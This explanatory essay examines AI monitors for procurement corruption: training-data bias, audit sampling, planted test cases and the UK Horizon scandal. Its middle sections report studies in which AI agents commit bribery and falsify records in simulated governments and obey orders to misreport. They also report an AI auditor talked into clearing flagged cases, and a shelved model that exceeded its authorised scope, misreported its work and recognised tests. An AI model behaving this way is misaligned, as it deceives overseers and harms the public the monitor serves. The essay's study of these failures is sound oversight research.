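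A well-connected group can exploit all these weaknesses at once. Suppose a minister's cousin controls four suppliers through his driver and some old classmates. The company register shows four unrelated owners. The suppliers bid against one another, so each tender seems competitive, and their lawyers keep the paperwork perfect. An auditor once started asking questions, but his superior moved him to another case. The monitor's data will show four reliable-looking companies with no sanctions. If the monitor counts uninvestigated companies as clean, it will also learn from these four what an honest supplier looks like.

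Data on connections can help if somebody has recorded them. In the Mexican study, features of the buyer-supplier network were more useful to the model than the traditional warning signs. The Greek model lets evidence about one firm affect the estimated risk of firms linked to it. But the cousin's friendship with the four owners isn't in any register, and if nobody has ever caught a member of his group, there is no known offence to raise suspicion about the others.

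### Language models and the text they learn from

A monitor built on a general language model needs few labelled cases, so it avoids part of this problem. But a company chose the text the model learned from and then tuned its answers, and the operator usually can't inspect either step. Governments also have some influence, because they produce or control much of the text freely available online.

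*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of that influence. The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, and looked for long passages shared with CulturaX, an open collection of web text used for training. They found matches in about 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove this material by blocking official websites.

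Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave the developers' models the first ten words of distinctive state phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that they had seen them in training.

The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary web text had weaker effects. This is good evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much scripted news has changed the answers of commercial models. The researchers say in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based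 LLMs* that recently added documents tend to influence a model more.

Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government. This is only a correlation, but Good Authority reported that a later test with GPT-5.5 found the same pattern. Waight and colleagues believe governments have so far influenced the models unintentionally, and worry that they will now do it on purpose.

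Publishers affect the mix too. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched open training data for pages from state media, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, the share of these pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, probably because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages. The researchers applied 2025 classifications to every year, but the 2022 ones gave a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, compared with 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in a related collection.

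Li and colleagues also found that when a model retrieved a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes, its answers moved towards that country's claims. A monitor that searches the news for background on a supplier could have the same weakness. If the state press praises the supplier and nobody else dares to write about it, the search will make the supplier look respectable.

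The developer's choices also seem to matter. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positive its description had been. Ratings varied with the language of the question and the region where the developer was based. They also varied between American companies. Google's model was more favourable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's to people associated with national sovereignty. Ratings of people the researchers had tagged for involvement in corruption also differed by language and region. The study did not identify the causes, and developers have since replaced the models it tested.

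None of this research tested a corruption monitor. A model that produces favourable text about a president may still flag an invoice for twice the market price. The danger is greater when the task requires judgement, such as assessing a ministry's claim that only one company could meet an urgent need.

A developer could also deliberately build hidden behaviour into a model. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testing may fail to reveal it.

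### Better data and their limits

An operator should document where its data come from. For each set of records, it could state who enters them, who can change them, which fields are often empty and how a case gets its label. The most useful figure would be the share of each agency's contracts that anyone has investigated. In the example, readers would see 25% for transport and 5% for health, and know not to compare the two scores. An operator can't document what an agency never recorded, though, and a dishonest one can write a false description.

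The state-media study calls for more openness about the data used to train language models. The work on CulturaX shows that outsiders who can read the text itself can discover things that a list of websites would not have revealed.

Random audits deal with selective labels most directly, because neither a friendly auditor nor an earlier score affects which cases get labelled. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni could train their model of Brazilian towns on such labels because the government had chosen which towns to audit by lottery. Random audits can also measure a monitor's errors, but they are expensive and their number can fall sharply. The appendix to the study by Ash and colleagues lists 340 audits in 2004 but only 120 in 2012. Random audits also yield few examples of rare offences. If 1% of contracts are corrupt, auditing 300 at random will give the model about three corrupt contracts to learn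 from.

Random audits also don't guarantee correct labels. An auditor can take a bribe, and a well-hidden kickback may leave no evidence in the file. Even honest readers disagree about what an audit report shows. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025), a study of municipal audit reports, describes the available hand labels as limited and inconsistent, and finds that models trained on them are sensitive to disagreements between labelers.

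If random audits are impossible, differences between auditors can partly replace them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach. Suppose an office randomly assigns 1,000 files to each of two auditors. Anna investigates 100 and finds 30 corrupt, while Boris investigates 400 and finds 60. Boris's 300 additional investigations found 30 more corrupt files, which suggests a corruption rate of about 10% among the files that Boris would open but Anna would not. This assumes that Boris would have opened every kind of file Anna opened and that both are equally skilled and honest. The paper calls some of the assumptions needed for exact answers overly strong. The comparison also can't be used to estimate corruption among files that neither auditor would open.

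Another option is to use labels that don't depend on investigators, so that a prosecutor can't change them by dropping a case. *VigIA*, a tool for procurement oversight agencies, learns to predict cost overruns and late delivery from open procurement data. But an overrun doesn't prove corruption, and a contract with a bribe built into the original price can finish on time and within budget.

If a neutral body trained the monitor, the agencies under scrutiny would no longer choose the examples. The body could set the labeling rules before seeing which ministries they affect, order random audits, and get records from banks and the tax office as well as from buyers. It would still depend on those records, and whoever appointed its directors could gain control of it. Buyl and colleagues object more fundamentally that ideological neutrality has no clear definition, so attempts to enforce it on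 language models invite political abuse. This objection is strong against an official body that decides how a model should describe a president, but much weaker against one that decides whether a ministry received the 500 computers it paid for.

A neutral body would also have less control over a language model than over a risk score. It could retrain a risk score on better labels, but it would probably have to start with a language model that a company had already trained. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is hard to remove particular influences from such a model without making it worse. The body could reduce the risk by asking the model narrower questions. For example, it could ask which clause excludes other bidders and require a quotation from the tender, which leaves less room for bias about the government than asking whether the ministry acted in good faith.

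## How AI models behave when given authority or asked to audit

A neutral body that asks its model narrow questions still depends on honest answers. Researchers have begun to test how far models can be trusted, for instance by giving them official powers or ordering them to cheat. Nobody has yet run such a test on a working procurement monitor, and most of the tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the results apply only partly to monitors in use today.

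### Governments staffed by models

In March 2026, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru built their AI judge to look for corruption in simulated governments made up entirely of language models. Each AI agent played an institution, such as the treasury, the central bank or parliament, with its own goals, powers and limits. The agents read about the state of the country and recent events, then wrote what they would do next. A coordinator called the Game Master passed on their messages and decided the outcome of each action. The researchers designed the Game Master not to introduce corruption itself.

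The researchers used three institutional templates. The "communist" template has 21 institutions, with power concentrated in a general secretary, a politburo and a planning agency. The "socialist" template has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and labour bodies with a formal say in policy. The "US federal" template has 28, including a president, Congress, courts and an audit office. These are rough sketches, and the researchers warn against reading the results as a comparison of real countries.

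The table shows how often simulation runs contained severe, direct corruption, such as bribery, theft, falsified records or favouritism. The figure after each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

| Model playing the institutions | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 10% | 17% |
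| Qwen 3.5 (0.8) | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 (2) | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 (4) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9) | 80% | 50% | 100% |

On a measure that also includes milder failures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 10% of runs under the socialist template and 80% under the federal one. So a model can look trustworthy in one institution and very bad in another.

### Does the institution matter more than the model?

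Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of a government affects corruption more than the choice of model does, at least among models that don't already fail nearly every time. This holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Changing the government structure changed the rate of severe corruption by 40 percentage points for each model, while switching between the models changed it by 10 to 40. Both models were safest under the socialist structure, but Claude did worst under the federal one and GPT-5 mini under the communist one. A designer choosing between those two structures would therefore have had to test their model in each.

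The claim does not hold for the table as a whole, where the choice of model affects the failure rate more than the choice of template. Average failure rates range from 17% to 100% across the six models, but only from 45% to 63% across the three templates. Without the Qwen model that failed every time, the models still vary more, from 17% to 77%, compared with 34% to 55% for the templates.

The researchers' suggestion that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm weak institutions doesn't fit their own results well. The largest Qwen model did better than the second largest in two of the three templates, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is surely more capable than either, did better than both in all three. Perhaps the small models write muddled text that the judge mistakes for corruption, though the study didn't test this.

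Each combination of model and template also had only 8 to 12 runs. Claude's 40% is four runs out of ten. If the federal and socialist templates were equally risky, chance would produce a gap as wide as four runs to none about 9% of the time. It would produce a gap as wide as the one on the broader measure, eight runs to one, only about 0.5% of the time.

The AI judge adds another uncertainty, because one segment scored as severe corruption marks the whole run as corrupt. The 180 runs averaged about 156 segments each. If the judge wrongly gave that score to one clean segment in a thousand, about 14% of honest runs would count as corrupt. At one in a hundred, 79% would. When human readers checked the judge's work, they agreed with 82% of its flags, and it had caught 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low. That may be true of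 segments, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of a run. However, Claude's ten clean runs under the socialist template suggest that the judge rarely makes this mistake with an orderly transcript.

The judge may also have flagged text that didn't show an agent doing anything wrong. One example of bribery in the appendix is a sentence about black-market syndicates paying off transport officers, but an honest ministry could write something similar when reporting a crime.

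The templates differ in their economies and number of institutions as well as in oversight, so the study can't show which feature made the difference. When the researchers removed the political labels from the prompts, GPT-5 mini showed the same broad pattern, so the word "communist" probably doesn't explain everything. They also say that light safeguards, such as a charter that began "No bribes. Disclose conflicts," reduced the risk in some settings. But the appendix marks the comparisons that would support this claim as not run, so there isn't yet enough evidence to rely on such a charter.

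*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences better by changing one institution at a time. In its game, five AI agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token given returns only 0.32 tokens to the giver, although the group gains overall. In some versions, a manager can see who gave what and punish or reward each agent.

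Supervision helped, but how much depended on the model being supervised. Without a manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed in every round, Grok 3 in 16% and Qwen Plus in none. With a manager, Grok contributed in every round, but Qwen contributed in only 56–76% and kept breaking its promises. Qwen agents contributed in 91–95% of rounds when their manager was a model from another company, whether Claude, Grok or GPT-4o.

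Paying the manager also changed the agents' behaviour. The agents elected a manager every five rounds and could send each other private messages, such as offers of a reward for a vote. After the researchers added a salary of five tokens a round for the manager, Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns and Claude's from 20 to about 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok made a few offers after making none before, while GPT-4o never made any. Seyedin and colleagues admit that it is hard to say whether a given deal was corruption or ordinary politics.

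The AI agents rarely voted out a manager, although Hurwicz hoped that voters could end the chain of guards watching other guards. Groups whose agents all ran the same model kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in only 4 of 48. The agents often voted for challengers, but they split their votes among several of them.

When the researchers concealed who had punished whom, Grok went from breaking none of its stated intentions to breaking 4.3% of them, and Claude from none to 2%. With five trials per set-up and no margins of error, these small differences could be noise. The researchers also told every agent to maximise its own earnings, so an agent that traded votes for a salary was doing roughly what they had asked. A procurement monitor normally earns nothing from its verdicts, and Kolt's warning against programming AI agents to value their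 own resources seems a good reason to keep it that way.

### Orders to cheat

A corrupt operator can use a model that has no goals of its own, as long as it follows his orders and he feels comfortable giving them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested both conditions in 13 experiments.

In the first two studies, people saw ten rolls of a die and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others passed the job to a simple computer program and chose how it would report:

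| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The researchers attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" knows he is cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. So it matters how an operator controls a monitor. An official who has to type the name of a supplier that the monitor should ignore will probably hesitate, and will leave evidence. He may find it much easier to ask the monitor to "reduce unnecessary delays", which a prosecutor would find much harder to use against him. Operators should therefore have to write exceptions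 as explicit rules.

The later studies tested whether the agent would obey. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a die game in ordinary language, then gave these to 975 other people and to language models. Many of the human agents told to cheat as much as possible reported honestly instead, even though they earned more by obeying. In a second, more realistic game, people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human agents obeyed about 25–40% of the orders to cheat fully. The models obeyed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

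The researchers also tested whether warnings would reduce cheating. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did little to stop most of the models in the die game. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting that named the task and came at the end of the user's message. Warnings in the system prompt generally worked less well. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded to every kind of warning, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 kept cheating most of the time in the die game unless the user's message included the flat ban. A paragraph about integrity is therefore probably weak protection for an AI monitor, particularly since a corrupt operator could delete it.

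All four models are old, and their successors may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents for the ten rolls, and nobody was exercising public authority. The lower rate in the tax game is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that models are more cautious when a request resembles a familiar offence. They might refuse an order to hide a bribe even more often. But a careful operator would tell the monitor to accept technical reasons for naming a single supplier, without mentioning a bribe. Many honest operators might give the same instruction, so even a very principled model would have little reason to refuse it.

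An operator can also look for a model that gives favourable results. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A ministry could similarly test several monitors on its own old contracts and buy the one that flagged the fewest.

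### Auditors that hear the other side

The party under scrutiny usually can't give the monitor orders, but it may be able to respond to a flag. It should be allowed to, because many flags are wrong and it often knows why. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2026 post by Krishnan on the blog Strange Loop Canon, tests whether such a response can also persuade an AI auditor to abandon a correct verdict.

Krishnan prepared 150 cases about procurement, exceptions to access rules, and model cards (documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and weaknesses). In each case, one AI system had made a decision with some evidence, but less than the policy required. A second AI system audited the decision and gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the test, the audited system replied before the auditor gave its final verdict.

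The auditor wrongly cleared none of 25 cases when it received no reply, but 12% when it received one. In these wrongly cleared cases, it first objected, then accepted the decision without new evidence, sometimes with caveats. Telling it to stay independent and stick to the evidence cut the rate to 4%. The remaining errors all concerned model cards, where the rules required more interpretation. They occurred mostly when the auditor had the raw evidence and the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning.

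This is one author's unreviewed test of unnamed models, and the samples are small. If the true error rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would still have about a 4% chance of showing no errors. If Krishnan used each case once, the 12% and 4% error rates together rest on fewer than 15 wrong clearances, so the benefit of the instruction is uncertain.

Another limit is that the test can't show whether the instruction also made the auditor reject good explanations. The correct verdict was always to object, so an auditor that ignored every reply would have had a perfect score. Rejecting good explanations would be a serious fault in procurement. Most of Alice's alerts on three state technology companies were unfounded, and a monitor that rejected every explanation would have kept every alert open.

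Krishnan proposes a rule that would preserve the right to reply. If the auditor objects that a requirement lacks support, it may clear the case only after it receives admissible evidence for that requirement, or withdraws the requirement and explains why. He concedes that the rule is strict, because a reply with no new facts may still correctly point out that the auditor misread the existing ones.

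For a corruption monitor, the rule seems worth its drawbacks, because somebody can check whether it was followed without judging the whole case. The monitor would store its first objection, the reply and any new document, and a person would approve each change from "suspicious" to "clear". A second model could do an initial check by comparing the evidence before and after the reply, though it might make the same mistakes as the monitor. The operator should also limit how many times a supplier can reply. If each reply had an independent 12% chance of getting a wrong clearance, a supplier allowed three replies would get one 32% of the time.

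Krishnan compares the AI auditor with the environmental auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, who reported less reliably when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. Nobody paid the AI auditor, but he argues that its independence depends on what it is given to read and who wrote that material. Strange Loop Canon's rough figures support this.

### The newest models

Evidence about the most advanced models comes mainly from the companies that make them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A monitor with these faults might search records that the law does not let it see, or claim to have checked a register that it never opened.

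There is some evidence on the other side, since OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release and the company released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the earlier public version, on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model can tell a test from real work, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in an audit office.

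None of this shows whether the newest models would hide corruption. An audit office would have to test its chosen model on its own kind of files and with its own instructions.

### What a bribe can still buy

A supplier who can't bribe the model can still bribe its operator or write a persuasive reply. The reply costs almost nothing and, unlike a bribe, may not be a crime.

Replacing people with a model also removes people who might have refused. Suppose an official needs three clerks to help him suppress a flag, and each has a 40% chance of obeying, the top of the human range in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues. If they decide independently, all three will obey about 6% of the time. A single model that obeys 95% of such orders would help him far more often. Real clerks may be more compliant, since they have careers to protect and a corrupt boss can choose whom to ask, but any of them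 could also talk to a journalist.

An audit office can test a model with a hundred dishonest instructions and a hundred misleading replies, and repeat the test after every update, whereas it can't offer a human inspector a hundred bribes before hiring him. Instructions to a model also exist as text, which an outsider can read if the operator has to keep it, while bribery between people often leaves no evidence except their conflicting memories.

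An AI monitor's resistance to bribery is a valuable safeguard when someone outside the operator's control can read everything the operator and the monitored party told the model, but a much weaker one when the operator alone keeps those records. Even with good records, the experiments suggest giving a model more freedom to raise flags than to close them. A wrong flag takes up some of an auditor's time and causes an honest supplier some trouble, but the supplier will complain about it, whereas nobody who benefits from a wrong clearance has any reason to report it.

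## How a monitor's mistakes are found

Since nobody complains about a wrong clearance, an audit office has to go looking for them. Suppose an AI monitor reads 100,000 contracts, of which 1% are corrupt. It flags 90% of the corrupt contracts and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones:

| | Corrupt | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
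| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The monitor judges 95% of all contracts correctly, but only 15% of its flags are right. Honest contracts are 99 times as common as corrupt ones, so even a low error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms. If 10% of the contracts were corrupt, 67% of the same monitor's flags would be right. Alice's mostly unfounded alerts on three Brazilian state companies are therefore weaker evidence against it than they seem. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide to a monitor's quality than the share of its flags that are right, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the contracts.

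The office finds false alarms by investigating the contracts the monitor flagged, often with help from the people under suspicion. These investigations never reveal the corrupt contracts that the monitor missed. The office would find the same 900 corrupt contracts whether the monitor had missed 100 others or 10,000.

This gives the operator a bad incentive. Suppose he raises the threshold for a flag, which cuts false alarms from 4,950 to 990 and correct flags from 900 to 600. His annual report will look better because the share of flags that are correct rises from 15% to 38%, but it will leave out the rise in misses from 100 to 400.

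### Drawing unflagged contracts by lot

The most direct way to find misses is to audit a random sample of the contracts the monitor did not flag. If 100 of the 94,150 unflagged contracts are corrupt, the office must fully check about 940 to find one on average, and even then it has a 37% chance of finding none.

A run of clean checks also helps the office estimate how many corrupt contracts the monitor missed. If 0.1% of the unflagged contracts were corrupt, the chance of drawing 3,000 in a row without finding one would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 3,000 clean checks the office can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of unflagged contracts are corrupt. (As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of checks.) That limit allows for up to 94 missed contracts. Since the monitor caught 900, it would then have caught at least about 90% of the corrupt contracts.

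If each check takes an auditor two days, 3,000 checks will occupy about 27 auditors for a year. Investigating all the flags at the same rate would take 53 auditors. Few audit offices can spare 27 people to check contracts that are nearly all honest. But showing that a monitor is bad takes far less work than showing that it is very good. If this monitor caught only half of the corrupt contracts, 600 checks would find about three that it had missed.

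Whoever runs the draw of contracts for audit can tamper with it by leaving a contract off the list or by redrawing until a friend's contract isn't chosen. The office can prevent redrawing by publishing a numbered list and then choosing contracts by the winning numbers of a later public lottery. Outsiders can check the list for omissions against the official gazette. Even when the draw is fair, the results depend on the auditors' honesty and skill, so the number of misses they find is a minimum.

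### Mixing the lottery with targeting

Tax authorities have the same problem on a larger scale. The IRS runs one set of audits to collect unpaid tax and another, on about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, to estimate how much tax people underreport. Critics object that the random audits burden honest taxpayers. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes.

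The researchers, some of whom worked at the IRS, used random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they already knew the results. Each year an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned what those audits had found a year later. It also had to estimate the average underreporting across all the returns. The researchers ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data:

| How the algorithm chose returns | Underreported tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
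|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Pure targeting found more than three times as much tax as the lottery, but it gave a distorted picture of the unaudited returns. Adding a small random share greatly reduced the distortion and cost little. Revenue differences among the three targeted methods were within the margin of error.

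Adaptive bin sampling, the researchers' method, groups returns by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups. It also records each return's chance of selection, which makes it possible to correct for the uneven draw. For example, a return with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten returns.

An audit office could use the same method to look for misses. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged contracts scored just below the threshold and include 80 of the 100 corrupt ones. The office checks 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 84,150. It would expect to find about eight corrupt contracts, roughly four times as many as if it had picked 2,000 at random from all the unflagged contracts. To estimate the total number missed, it counts each corrupt contract found in the first group as 10 and each one found in the second as 84.

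Because of those weights, one lucky find among the low-scoring contracts would roughly double the estimate, which is the drawback in the last row of the table. The method is right on average, but any year's figure may be far off. Henderson and colleagues reduced the spread to 24.5% by giving up about $1 million in revenue over the nine years.

Nobody in the paper's data was trying to manipulate the scores. In a corruption monitor, an official who lowered a friend's risk score would also lower the friend's chance of being checked. One of the paper's settings guarantees every risk group a minimum chance of selection. The researchers added it to make the estimates steadier, but an audit office would also need it to guard against manipulation, because even contracts with the lowest scores could then be checked.

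### Planting cases with known answers

An audit office can apply Rahman's idea of secret tests by adding altered tenders to the monitor's queue. If the monitor flags 90 out of 100 planted cases, its true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. The office would have to audit about 10,000 randomly chosen contracts to find 100 that were actually corrupt, assuming a corruption rate of 1%.

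Planted cases test only for the kinds of wrongdoing that somebody thought of planting, and they have to look real. Officials and the software would both easily spot an invented supplier with no tax record or past contracts. A better method would be to copy a finished, honest tender and change one thing, for instance by adding a requirement that only one manufacturer's laptops meet. Language models may recognise even these cases as tests, as OpenAI's latest model shows signs of doing in other tests. If a monitor catches nearly all of the planted cases while random audits keep finding wrongdoing it missed, the planted cases were too easy or somebody knew which they were.

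Planted cases can also reveal a secret exemption. The tester submits the same suspicious tender twice, once with a well-connected supplier's name and once with an ordinary competitor's. If the monitor flags only the competitor, it may be exempting the supplier. The difference could also come from the companies' records, which the monitor looks up, so the tester has to choose companies with similar histories.

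Anyone who knows the list of planted cases can ruin the test by selling the list or by making sure the monitor flags everything on it. The people who prepare the cases should therefore work outside the operator's control and deposit a sealed list before the test begins. They also need a way to stop a planted case before it reaches the police or the press, because the test could otherwise end with a false accusation against a real company.

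### What tips and convictions add

Whistleblowers can report a cash payment or a threat that left no trace in the tender file. Investigators can also use their tips to estimate how many corrupt contracts the monitor misses. Suppose tips lead to 50 corrupt contracts, and the monitor had flagged only 30 of them. This suggests that it catches about 60% of corrupt contracts. If its flags have led to 900 proven cases, there are about 1,500 corrupt contracts in total, and the monitor has missed about 600.

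The calculation assumes that people are as likely to report a case the monitor flagged as one it missed. They may be more likely to speak up when nobody else seems to have noticed, which would make the monitor look worse than it is. Tips are inexpensive for an audit office to collect, but whistleblowers can lose their careers. A manager can frighten staff into silence, and a rival can invent an accusation. An operator who receives the tips can suppress those that embarrass him, so tips about missed cases should go to somebody else.

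Checking the monitor against later convictions takes even less work, because prosecutors and courts have already established the wrongdoing. But convictions come years late and in small numbers, and a prosecutor can keep a case out of the count by dropping it. The office should leave out cases that began with one of the monitor's own flags, since the monitor caught those.

Convictions are a misleading check on monitoring software if the court relied on the software's output. British courts convicted more than 700 people who ran post offices, on evidence from an accounting system that was often wrong. Anyone who had tested that system against the court records would have wrongly concluded that it was very good at detecting theft.

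### The Post Office and Horizon

The system, called Horizon, mainly kept accounts and was not modern AI. The Post Office, a state-owned company, introduced it in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, self-employed people who often run a small shop as well, ran most of these branches. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, which in England and Wales it could do without the police or the public prosecutor.

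Software faults had caused many of the shortfalls. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, evidence to the public inquiry showed the Post Office knew of faults that a subpostmaster could not have seen. The Post Office did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

The law made this much easier. Section 69 of a 1984 act had required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing it, and the Post Office also argued for repeal. The repeal took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began. From then on, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.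 Paul Marshall, a barrister, blames the change on the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them.

The evidence a subpostmaster needed to rebut the presumption was in the records of the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. A defendant who didn't know which fault to ask about had little chance of getting it.

A presumption of this kind can mislead a court even though most computers are right nearly all the time. Suppose a system keeps monthly accounts for 10,000 branches and gets 99.9% of them right. It will still produce 120 wrong accounts a year. If each shows a false shortfall, 120 innocent people will have to explain missing money, and an expert can truthfully testify at each trial that the system is 99.9% reliable. The court needs a different figure, the share of reported shortfalls that are real. Similarly, a monitor that is right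 about 95% of contracts can be wrong about 85% of the ones it flags.

### How the errors came out

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, and by September some of those affected had formed an action group. When seven people who have never met report similar unexplained shortfalls, a software fault seems more likely than the theft or carelessness that a single case would suggest.

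The Post Office later brought in Second Sight, a firm of independent forensic investigators, and set up a mediation scheme. In 2015 it dismissed the firm and ended the scheme, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports. It then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting a group of subpostmasters in the High Court. In 2019 the court found that Horizon had been unreliable. Courts began to overturn the convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash most of the rest.

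Exposing the faults took twenty years, although the Post Office had evidence of them for much of that time. They came to light because people compared complaints, journalists published them, and a court could order the Post Office to hand over its records. An equivalent for an AI monitor would be a public record, kept by someone other than the operator, of how many flags people dispute and what happened to each dispute.

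Correcting the errors has also taken a long time. By May 2026 one compensation scheme had paid more than £940 million to over 11,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters*. The government was setting up a separate process for claimants with incomplete or no records of their shortfalls. An operator that deletes a monitor's old flags could likewise leave innocent people unable to prove they were ever flagged.

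Other cases are still open. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with support from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the reviews of these prosecutions were running late. *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reported in October that an advisory board on Horizon compensation was worried that investigations into the lawyers involved could fail because the legal regulators lack powers.

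### Where reform of the presumption stands

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, but the presumption was still in place more than a year later. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have made prosecutors give "a reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the idea of admissibility requirements, partly because it expects AI and deepfakes to reach the criminal courts (JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

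Ministers have long objected that changing the burden of proof could cause great delays, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron, an independent member, replied that evidence so pervasive could hardly "remain above the law". Both have a point. It would be absurd to call an engineer to prove that a phone had stored a text message correctly, but courts could ask for more proof when the software itself produced the accusation, as Horizon did when it reported a shortfall and an AI monitor does when it flags suspected wrongdoing.

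At the bill's next stage in March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to remove the presumption and let court rules set out how defendants could challenge computer evidence. The government preferred to rely on the existing Criminal Procedure Rules alone. Several peers pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix". According to Parallel Parliament, she also asked how a defendant could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New rules about challenging evidence will achieve little unless they address this problem.

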